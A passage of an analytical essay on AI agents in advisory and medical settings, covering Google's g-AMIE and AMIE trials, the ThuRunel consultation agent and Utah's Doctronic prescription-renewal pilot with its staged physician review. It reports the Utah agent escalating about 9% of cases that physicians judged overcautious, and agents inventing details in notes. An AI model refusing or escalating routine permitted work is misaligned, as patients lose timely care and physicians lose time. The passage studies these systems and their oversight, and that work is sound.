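LookOut had only one user, so its designers could treat the value of an outcome as its value to her. In an advisory meeting, the client and the adviser may value the same outcome differently. A warning that a fund is too risky is very useful to the client, but it may lose the adviser a sale. Horvitz let users change LookOut's values or set the two thresholds themselves. If an adviser or a bank could do the same, they could suppress the warning by assigning a large penalty to interruptions. The calculation works the same way whoever's interests the values reflect, so somebody has to decide which actions the professional may restrict and which the agent must take for the client. Bucher and colleagues leave this question open when they give the adviser control over the agent's output in every situation.

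### Whether the agent can judge the moment

An agent has to recognise a situation to adapt to it. The filmed meeting followed a set order, so it would be simple to schedule more freedom for the agent in the portfolio discussion than in the welcome. But clients also bring up private matters later in the meeting. An agent following the schedule could respond with a chart when a client choosing between two funds mentions that she is ill and might need the money soon.

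Recognising what matters to a client is difficult even with her details in writing. Hens and Nordlie (2025) compared risk profiles drawn up by ChatGPT and Bard with those drawn up by bankers. According to a summary by the University of Zurich's Department of Finance, about half the cases showed no significant difference, and the economic differences were minor overall. Yet the chatbots often relied on simple rules and missed important client details. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But an agent can come close to the professionals on average and still miss a fact that should have changed its behaviour.

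The agent's confidence also has to be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose, using the numbers from the illustration, that the agent is 98% sure the client wants a trade and goes ahead without asking. If the figure is accurate, acting is worth 0.80 and asking 0.78, a gain of only 0.02. If the agent is in fact right 90% of the time, acting is worth nothing, while asking would have been worth 0.70. Overestimating its accuracy by eight percentage points therefore loses 0.70, far more than the 0.02 it stood to gain by not asking.

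Overconfidence does less damage with charts. An agent that is 85% sure but right only 75% of the time loses just 0.05 by acting instead of asking. This supports the central claim that different tasks call for different degrees of independence. It also suggests that designers should base an agent's independence mainly on how much harm a mistake would do, and less on how sure the agent is.

Calibration requires feedback, and some tasks supply more of it than others. LookOut could learn that a message was relevant when its user opened her calendar soon after reading it. A bank agent could learn from whether people confirm or cancel trades. But no one records that a moment was too private for an interruption. The client may say less afterward, and the agent couldn't tell what she had left out. The agent is therefore likely to be least reliable in judging intimacy, on which Bucher and colleagues'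 second principle depends.

### Whether people can predict a changing agent

Shneiderman holds that successful designs are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". An agent that behaves differently from one moment to the next risks being less predictable and also less controllable, since it is hard to stop an unexpected action in time. Mo's users had this problem with one kind of behaviour, the detection of trades. An agent that also changed its voice, role and initiative would give them more to keep track of.

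An adviser who works with the agent every day could get used to its varying independence, but a client might meet it only once or twice a year. In *Secondary Mental Models*, Eckhardt, Bucher and colleagues (2023) tested a bank agent with 24 clients, who had difficulty using it, partly because they expected it to work differently from how its designers intended. Bucher and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn the adviser's habits, which could make it easier for him to predict without making it any clearer to the client.

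Bucher and colleagues describe a range from small changes that designers fix in advance to large ones that the agent learns by itself. Learned changes might fit each meeting better, but people can understand fixed ones before the meeting. A bank could decide, for example, that the agent always takes notes, may show charts unasked, and never trades until both people have confirmed. The adviser could explain these rules to the client in under a minute.

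Commercial products already divide the work by task. Salesforce describes its Meeting Concierge, which it scheduled for general release in June 2026, as a tool that records an adviser's meeting and offers guidance during it. The tool assigns follow-up tasks automatically but writes its summaries for the adviser's approval. This design shows that an agent's independence can vary without the agent having to judge how people in the meeting feel, although the seller's own description is not evidence that the division works well.

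Fixed rules will sometimes make the agent clumsy. It may show a chart at a bad moment or ask about a trade that everyone has plainly agreed on. For harmless actions, a bank might reasonably accept some unpredictability in exchange for a smoother conversation. It has less reason to when the client asks to keep something off the record, because she needs to know that recording will stop whenever she asks, however the agent assesses the situation.

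## The case for an agent that works alone and a professional who signs off

A fixed rule can also govern a whole consultation. Under the sign-off arrangement, which Google's g-AMIE follows, the professional gives up control of the conversation but still controls the advice: the agent interviews the patient alone, and a licensed professional later decides what advice the patient receives.

Supporters argue that this arrangement makes better use of professionals' time. *ThuRunel* (Chen, 2026), a paper on an agent for cosmetic medicine, divides advice into an early phase that takes a lot of time but little expertise, and a late phase that needs a specialist but only a short account of the client's needs. A specialist who handles both spends expensive hours collecting facts and reassuring clients. Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026), in *AI co-clinician*, cite a World Health Organization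 forecast of a global shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. They expect medicine to move towards "triadic care", in which agents help patients under the clinical authority of the patients' own physicians. Google DeepMind has started a research programme on it.

The arrangement also resembles existing medical practice. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the law requires a licensed professional to answer for individual diagnosis and treatment. Physicians often supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients themselves but have less training. In some places, a physician must co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that these clinicians propose. Google's g-AMIE extends the co-signing requirement to all individual advice.

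### How g-AMIE interviews a patient

g-AMIE is the guardrailed version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for medical conversations. It must not give individual advice about diagnoses, treatments, tests, referrals or changes of habits.

The interview has three phases. In the first, the agent asks about the main complaint, its history, and the patient's medical and personal background. Before each reply, it updates a summary and uses it to decide what to ask next. It moves on when it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches the turn limit.

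In the second phase, the agent tests that list by asking questions that would help tell the candidates apart, and it revises the list after every answer. In the third, it reads a summary back to the patient, asks her to correct it, invites questions, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript.

The summary can prompt patients to mention things that the agent's questions missed. In one simulated case, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When the agent asked whether it had left anything out, she described a symptom it had not asked about. Her vomit had looked as if it had coffee grounds in it, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach.

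The second phase also shows that g-AMIE forms a diagnosis during the interview and chooses its questions based on it, much as a physician would. The rule restricts only what g-AMIE tells the patient.

Patients want to know what is wrong with them, and a language model trained to be helpful may tell them. The guardrail agent therefore checks every reply and can try up to three times per turn to rewrite one that contains individual advice. When the woman with stomach pain asked whether it could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged her worry but said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

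To check the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations with AMIE. All three agreed on only 80% of the turns. The researchers used the labels of the two students who agreed with each other most often, and the guardrail's labels matched these about 96% of the time. Over a dozen replies, a 4% error rate would produce at least one error in nearly four conversations out of ten, though some of these would be needless rewrites of harmless replies. The guardrail is a second safeguard, because the dialogue agent is also instructed to avoid advice.

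### What the physician sees and decides

After the interview, a third program writes a note in the format physicians call SOAP. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers measurements such as temperature, "assessment" gives the likely diagnoses with reasons, and "plan" lists the next steps. The program writes the factual sections first and bases the diagnoses on them. It then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

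The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which Google designed with help from ten outpatient physicians. All ten wanted the SOAP format, and all wanted access to the full conversation to see how the agent had reached its conclusions. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right.

In interviews, seven physicians who had used the cockpit said they needed more options than sending the message or requesting a follow-up consultation. They wanted to be able to call the patient, order a test, or send an ambulance in an emergency. They also found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once.

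### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases with known diagnoses. An actor played each case three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate panel of 19 physicians rated the outcome.

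| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the ban on individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely broke it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted by the reviewing physician, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis no better after the reviewer's edits | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

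g-AMIE kept to the ban about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, and much better than the physicians. But only one person rated each interview, and the students' disagreements suggest that a second rater would have judged some of them differently. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful. In one of the clear cases, a physician told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that they would order blood work because it was important to adjust her dose. This would be good care in ordinary practice, and it counted as a violation only because the reviewing physician had not approved it yet.

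A program built on the same Gemini model as g-AMIE produced the diagnostic scores by comparing each answer with the known diagnosis. The physicians on the panel also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher than those of either human group, so the ranking does not depend on the program alone. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on g-AMIE's list in 91.7% of cases.

Its plans were weaker, though according to the same program they still contained more of the steps in the model answers (38.5%) than those of the two human groups (33% to 34%). All three groups often failed to refer patients or send them for more urgent care when the case required it. This matters for sign-off because a reviewer who trusts the draft may not notice what it leaves out.

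Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations came from an earlier study of AMIE rather than the same trial. Physicians normally talk to patients, which may well be faster than typing, so the saving over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. The saving would fall to about a third if every g-AMIE case in which the reviewer asked for a follow-up (6.7%) then required a full consultation.

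### What the reviewing physicians changed

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases, left its quality unchanged in 43 and made it worse in 13. When the same reviewers edited human clinicians' work, they improved the diagnosis in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other group's.

Part of the difference is probably statistical, because a good draft has more room to get worse than to improve, while a poor one has more room to improve. The reviewers also had no training for the task and could not ask the patient anything. Many of their edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A busy colleague might welcome the shorter notes, but a panel of raters might mark them down.

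Edits did improve g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, and the reviewers consistently corrected details that the agent had invented or got wrong. In one note, the agent left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The human clinicians misremembered details at a similar or higher rate.

The reviewing physician added safety advice to the message for the woman with stomach pain, but did not name a drug and dose to reduce stomach acid or specify a test for the bacterium that often causes ulcers. The reviewed plans from the human interviews included both. Across all the g-AMIE cases, the panel judged that the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately 43.3% of the time.

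These results weaken the claim that sign-off makes the advice more accurate, at least for typical cases. They are weaker evidence about rare, dangerous mistakes, since 60 cases are too few to contain many of them. A physician who makes small, needless changes to most drafts but occasionally catches a dangerous mistake could still be worth having. Sign-off also gives the patient a named person who answers for the decision, even when the physician changes nothing.

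### Why the trial underrates clinicians

Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, warn that the trial probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly, because its designers built the workflow around the strengths of an AI system. The table therefore does not show that g-AMIE is a better diagnostician than a physician.

Medical schools often teach physicians to tie each question to a possible diagnosis, and in practice physicians discuss their thinking with the patient as they go. The trial asked them to suppress this habit in a typed conversation, without any training. A language model follows such an instruction easily. Nursing education puts more weight on letting patients give their full history, which may be why the nurse practitioners and physician assistants coped better. They also had more experience, with medians of eight and six years,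 compared with four and a half for the physicians.

The clinicians also had to write every note and message themselves, while g-AMIE could easily produce long ones. The researchers did not test clinicians who had an AI assistant to draft the paperwork, although that is a realistic alternative to an agent that works alone.

g-AMIE also scored higher on thoroughness. Each case came with ten "red flag" symptoms to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. But a good clinician would not ask about every red flag, because earlier answers make some of them irrelevant.

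The trial shows that an agent can conduct an interview under these limits and give a physician material that is usually good enough to act on. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since released much stronger models, so the agent's scores underestimate what such a system could do now. Finding out how it compares with clinicians working in their normal way would still require a study with real patients.

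### A hundred patients in Boston

Between April and November 2025, a team from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tried a version of AMIE at the hospital's primary care practice in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults with urgent but non-emergency complaints each had a typed conversation with the agent up to five days before their appointment.

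This version had more freedom than g-AMIE. At the end of the conversation, it told patients about possible diagnoses that no physician had approved and, if they asked, about next steps, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor. To compensate, the researchers had a physician watch every conversation live over a video call. Patients shared their screens, and the physician's camera and microphone were off.

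The supervisor had to step in if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation caused the patient serious distress, if the supervisor saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The doctor at the later appointment was always someone else, who received the transcript and a summary.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors spoke to patients in three cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the agent had said that an operation was still to come, and the supervisor corrected it because the patient had already had the operation.

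To judge the diagnoses, three physicians read each patient's records eight weeks after the appointment and settled on the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two patients had missed the appointment, which left 98.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55 of 98 | 56% |
| In the first three | 73 of 98 | 75% |
| In the first seven | 88 of 98 | 90% |

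The 90% figure is useful to a doctor who wants a reminder of what to consider. It would be less reassuring to a patient acting alone, because the agent's first suggestion was wrong in 44% of cases.

Physicians who did not know the source of each plan also compared AMIE's proposals with those of the doctors who saw the patients. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patients and read their medical records, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. It therefore had reason to keep more possibilities open and propose more tests. The doctors also had AMIE's transcript, so the comparison was partly between AMIE alone and doctors with AMIE's help.

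In 16 of the 60 questionnaires that doctors completed, they reported that they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment. In 75% of the other 44, they found preparing with this material helpful, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, doctors compared the summaries to those of a third-year medical student and said that appointments had shifted from gathering information to checking it.

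### What a study without a control group can show

The Boston study can show whether AMIE works in a busy clinic, how often particular problems occur, and what people think of it. But because every patient used AMIE, the study cannot show what would have happened without it. The patients might have received the same diagnoses as quickly, and the doctors might have prepared just as well from a paper questionnaire.

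Even though none of the 100 conversations had to be stopped for safety, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and at a 3% rate more than 40 of them would have called for a stop.

The patients were also easier than average to keep safe. The researchers excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Participants needed a computer and were younger than the practice's usual urgent-care patients. They knew a physician was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing the agent's limits.

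Patients had a better opinion of AI after the conversation than before it, but they answered the second survey after the supervising physician had talked to them and cleared up any mistakes. The study had no group that talked to only the agent or only the physician, so it is unclear which of them improved the patients' opinion.

The diagnostic result has a similar problem. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on clinical judgement. Many of the doctors making those judgements had read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced them, AMIE would seem more accurate than it was. AMIE also did well in the 46 cases that a test confirmed, though slightly less well than in the others, so such influence is unlikely to explain most of its success.

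A randomised trial could answer these questions by assigning some patients to the agent and others to the usual procedure, then comparing diagnoses, costs and health some months later. The Boston study was a reasonable step before one, because it would be hard to justify giving the agent to thousands of patients before observing its use with a hundred.

### Deciding what to hand over

Both of Google's systems give the doctor a long record. Chen's agent, ThuRunel, is more selective. During a conversation, it decides what to ask, when to stop asking, which of the client's questions to answer itself, and what to forward to the specialist. Chen calls this "dynamic decoupling" and developed it for China's cosmetic medicine market, where junior consultants usually do the early work.

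The agent fills in a form with 12 fields in three tiers. The first tier covers the information the specialist must have, such as the main complaint, the part of the body, the budget, and any contraindication (a reason a treatment could be dangerous for this client). The second covers preferences, such as how much recovery time the client can accept, and the third covers details like contact information. When the first tier is complete, the agent can prepare the handover. A separate check blocks any reply in which the agent makes a diagnosis or claims to have confirmed a booking.

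In one example, a 20-year-old client wants a slimmer face without surgery. While giving her budget, she mentions that her skin is sometimes a bit sensitive. This doesn't settle whether she has any contraindications, so the agent asks whether she has ever reacted badly to an injection. She says she has reacted to hyaluronic acid, a common filler. The brief for the specialist lists this reaction along with her age, aim, chosen plan, recovery time and estimated cost, and names a suitable doctor.

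Chen compared ThuRunel with eleven other systems on 400 simulated consultations. The systems that came closest to it were general models from OpenAI and Anthropic with detailed instructions for the task.

| | ThuRunel | Best rival reported |
|---|---|---|
| All fields filled | 88.3% | 82.4% |
| First-tier fields filled | 90.3% | 78.2% |
| Turns needed to complete the first tier | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Share of the brief that the specialist can use | 91.4% | 84.6% |
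| Respect for professional boundaries, out of 100 | 96.0 | 85.3 |

The gap for the first tier may be smaller than it looks, because Chen reports those figures for only three of the rivals and omits the Anthropic model, which had filled the most fields overall. Another language model scored everything in the table except respect for boundaries, which three people rated. The clients were simulated, and no specialist used the briefs to treat anyone. Chen also founded and runs the company behind the product.

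When Chen removed the part of the program that tracks the form, the share of fields filled fell from 88.3% to 74.1%. A fixed list of what the specialist needs seems to make an agent more thorough than instructions alone. Even so, nearly one in ten of the most important fields stayed empty, and nearly one in five did with clients who contradicted themselves. A brief should therefore state clearly what the agent failed to find out, because a specialist is less likely to notice a gap in a short document than in a transcript.

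The example also shows how a handover can come too late. By the time the brief reached the specialist, the client had chosen a "balanced plan" with a medium dose, although nobody qualified had considered her reaction to the filler. The specialist could still refuse, but would have to talk her out of her decision while working in a clinic that earns money from the treatment. g-AMIE's stricter rule avoids this, because the patient isn't told about a plan until a physician has approved it.

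ThuRunel's public website explains procedures and their risks, does not give diagnoses, prices or individual plans, and ends with a list of questions for the client to take to a doctor of her choice. No professional reviews the conversation, so the client has to tell the doctor the relevant facts herself.

### Watching live or signing off later

Live supervision takes a lot of physicians' time. In Boston a physician sat through each conversation, helped some patients to set up the video call, and talked to them afterwards, in addition to the ordinary appointment. One physician could watch only one conversation at a time, and patients could use the agent only when a supervisor was free. Patients also could not use mobile phones because of the screen-sharing, and roughly 7% of the patients who enrolled could not finish because of problems with their devices.

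With later sign-off, a patient can talk to the agent at midnight and the physician can review the case the next morning. If a review takes 60% as long as a text consultation, a physician can review five cases in the time three consultations take. Vedadi and colleagues chose the design largely for this reason, arguing that live supervision cannot serve more patients than there are clinicians available to watch.

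Some services fall in between. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan (not the Swiss bank agent of the same name). A general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes and can edit them or take over the conversation. With Therabot, a mental health chatbot, clinicians can step in within minutes.

| | Live supervision in Boston | Alan's checks within 15 minutes | Later sign-off with g-AMIE |
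|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's work | Watch the whole conversation, then talk to the patient | Rate every reply, then review the transcript and write a summary | Review and edit the note and message |
| What the patient may hear before a physician checks it | Possible diagnoses | Replies from the last few minutes | Questions and general information |
| What the physician can prevent | Harm during the conversation | Harm that develops over several replies | Wrong or unsuitable advice |
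| Main weakness | Cost | A doctor must be on call | Nobody is there if the patient needs urgent help |

The two methods protect patients from different things. A live supervisor can respond to distress or an emergency, but must judge each statement as it appears and cannot take it back once the patient has read it. A physician who signs off later has time to think and can rewrite the advice before the patient sees it, but will learn of an emergency only when they open the file. Of the three remarks that supervisors made in Boston, the two about emergencies would have been much less useful a day later. The third, about the date of the operation, could have come from a reviewer at any time before the appointment.

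Later sign-off is therefore the better choice for routine complaints, provided that the agent withholds its advice until then. When an agent gives possible diagnoses during the conversation, as the Boston version did, the patient hears them before a professional has approved them. Live supervision makes most sense while a system is new, or for patients whose condition could change within hours.

A clinic could combine the two by having the agent call a physician immediately when it detects danger and leave everything else for later review. The woman who mentioned coffee grounds in her vomit would then not have to wait for someone to open her file. But this depends on the agent recognising an emergency, and there is no evidence from the Boston study that it can, because none of the 100 patients needed emergency care.

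## The case for an agent that decides routine cases and calls a professional for the rest

Having a professional sign off on every case takes up their time even when there is almost nothing to decide. If the agent instead settles routine cases itself and escalates the rest, the professional's workload depends on the number of difficult cases, not the number of clients. But if the agent mistakes a difficult case for a routine one, no professional sees it in time, so the rules for escalating are very important.

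Utah is testing this arrangement with prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the company's agent authorise renewals, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals. The service opened around the turn of the year. Physicians are to check every renewal before it is issued at first, then check renewals after they are issued, and finally check only a sample.

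### Why Utah began with renewals

People with high blood pressure or diabetes may take the same medicine for years, and a clinician has to renew the prescription each time it runs out. In its proposal to the state of Utah, Doctronic argues that these renewals are mostly routine. Clinicians often renew without contacting the patient, or ask a standard set of questions, but the work still takes much of their time. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

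The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes a similar argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, by one estimate, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The agent could renew a prescription in minutes. The memorandum also cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and to $100–300 billion in avoidable spending.

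Even opponents accept that routine refills can be too hard to get. In MS NOW's *Letting AI process refills is the wrong solution to a pressing problem*, an emergency physician describes a woman in her sixties who had run out of blood pressure medicine. She couldn't see her doctor for weeks or get anyone to approve a renewal by phone, so she waited four hours in an emergency room for a drug she had taken successfully for five years. The physician still opposes the pilot because it removes the doctor from the decision instead of making doctors easier to see.

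Renewals by the agent are also cheap. Doctronic charges $4 for one, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, while the company's proposal puts a video visit with one of its physicians at $39. But the $4 fee is temporary, and the company charges it while physicians are still checking the agent's work, so it may not reflect what the service costs to run.

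The argument from access is sound, but the pilot could achieve less than the national figures suggest. People also miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not solve those problems. In an emergency, Utah's pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of many medicines, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The agent would therefore most help patients who have no regular doctor and need renewals month after month, and nobody else is monitoring these patients.

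### What the agent may decide

The contract allows the agent to renew only medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, from a list of 192, most of them for chronic conditions. Each renewal can last 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

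A patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks whether the medicine is working, whether she has had side effects, what else she takes, and whether her health or allergies have changed. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends the renewal. Once it is allowed to act alone, it will send the prescription straight to her pharmacy.

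The case goes to a physician instead if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, or her condition is too complicated for the guidelines. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal must carry a label saying that an AI system produced it, and the pharmacist who receives it can refer it back to a physician. But if the agent can't confirm who the patient is or read the medicine label, it turns her away with an email address for technical support. Under the contract, that is not a reason to call a physician, although a patient who struggles with the photographs may need the medicine as much as anyone.

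In May 2026 the state proposed stricter rules for some of the riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding, the agent would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned operations. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the case would go to a physician. The state also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.

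These are good rules for a patient who knows the answers, but some of the relevant facts are in records that the agent may not have. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on this problem: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state's memorandum calls Surescripts a "fill record", in contrast to the "clinical narrative" in a doctor's files. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but it does not reliably show that her kidneys are failing, that her blood pressure has dropped too low, or that a specialist told her last month to stop taking the drug.

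The state considered requiring Doctronic to have access to patients' health records but decided against it. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason when they decline. A requirement would shut out people who have no regular doctor. The state also argues that ordinary practice is often no better informed, because clinicians approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen.

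The memorandum weakens this defence in two places. It concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term disease, and that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor at least meets the patient. It also says that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but proposes to require blood tests for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. Where a renewal depends on a test result, requiring the result and escalating the case when it is missing would be safer than relying on the patient to mention a problem she may not know about.

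### What 250 clean cases can prove

The contract removes the physicians' review in three stages, with the first 250 patients in stage one and the next 1,000 in stage two. But Becker's Hospital Review and Nonalgorithmic both describe these numbers as applying to each class of medicine. On that reading, the stage-one total would be at least 2,250 instead of 250, because the drug list has at least nine classes.

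| Stage | Cases under the contract | When a physician looks | Highest error rate compatible with no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Soon after the agent issues the renewal | 0.3% |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards | Depends on the number sampled |

The last column uses the standard calculation for a run without errors. If the agent makes a serious error in a share *r* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* independent cases is:

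(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If physicians check a set of cases and find no serious errors, the highest error rate *r* still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce that result 5% of the time. For 250 cases, *r* is about 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Over 100,000 renewals, those rates would mean up to about 1,200 and 300 serious errors. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, physicians would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no serious errors.

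The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the ones already checked. If the 250 patients are spread across all 192 drugs, physicians see an average of 1.3 patients per drug. They might check dozens of renewals for common blood pressure pills and none for flecainide. Counting by class would help, but a class can still combine safe drugs with dangerous ones, as the contract does by putting aspirin and apixaban in the same class.

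Stage three would be poor at catching rare errors. Suppose the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are dangerous. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals, each dangerous one has a 90% chance of going unreviewed, so they would miss all ten in about 35% of months. With a 5% sample, they would miss all ten in about 60% of months. A random sample can show that an agent has become much worse, but it can't protect the individual patient. The state could learn more in the same hours by having physicians check every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the rest.

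Reaching a threshold does not commit the state to starting the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical board in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that the agent must show "consistent safety" in each stage before the next begins. The contract names the measures to watch, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for them, so officials have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

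### The first nine months

Utah has released results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. As shares of all cases:

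| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% (physician wanted more information) |
| Agent escalated | 19.3% | 8.7% (physician thought it overcautious) |

The disagreements in which the agent was overcautious (8.7%) took some of physicians' time and caused patients some delay. The state's AI office rightly called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The other disagreements (6.5%) matter more in deciding whether to let the agent act alone. They make up about one in eleven of the prescriptions it would have sent to a pharmacy, and in each case a physician wanted more information first.

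Many of these cases were probably harmless. The State of Utah's undated presentation *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk. If two physicians would also disagree about one renewal in eleven, nobody can expect the agent to do much better. But the agent's mistakes could be more serious even if it disagrees with physicians no more often than they disagree with each other. Two doctors may differ over whether a blood test from eight months ago is recent enough, while an agent may fail to ask about a symptom that both doctors would have asked about.

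The reviewing physicians also based their judgement on the information the agent had gathered. They could notice a missing test result, but would have had trouble noticing that the patient had misunderstood a question. Agreement between agent and physician is therefore better evidence that the agent reasons well than that it interviews well.

Doctronic's own figures are higher. In 2025 the company told the state that, in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its agent's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. The study did not cover renewals, and Doctronic's two founders were among its authors. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has more recently claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events in the pilot itself.

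Later data suggest that the agent does less of the work than the 72% implies. On 22 October 2026 the radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the agent completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. The two sets probably count different things. The state's percentages may leave out people who gave up halfway, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. Still, most people who asked for a renewal did not get one from the agent, which weakens the access argument for the service as it stands.

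Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewers disagreed with the agent. If all 13 were among the completed requests, the rate was above 2%, which is higher than the 1.2% that would still have been possible after 250 renewals with no problems. Nobody has reported a serious injury, but during the first stage a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient. The absence of injuries therefore shows that the agent and the physicians are safe together, but it is weak evidence about the agent alone.

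The pilot has stayed in that first stage longer than the company expected. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, physicians still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). In practice, then, Utah's pilot has so far tested physician sign-off rather than escalation, and it has saved physicians little time. After about three months, officials wrote on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that they had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

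### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, who may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. Without this reassessment, people may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service had started.

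The state refused the next day. In its letter, it noted that a physician reviews every renewal in the first stage, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. In a statement to the press, officials called the board's concerns "rooted in misperceptions", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle also cited physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase and "continued physician involvement throughout" in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

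The state's reply is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which is to renewals without a clinician's reassessment. The later stages are meant to allow those renewals. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made this argument in May, warning that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

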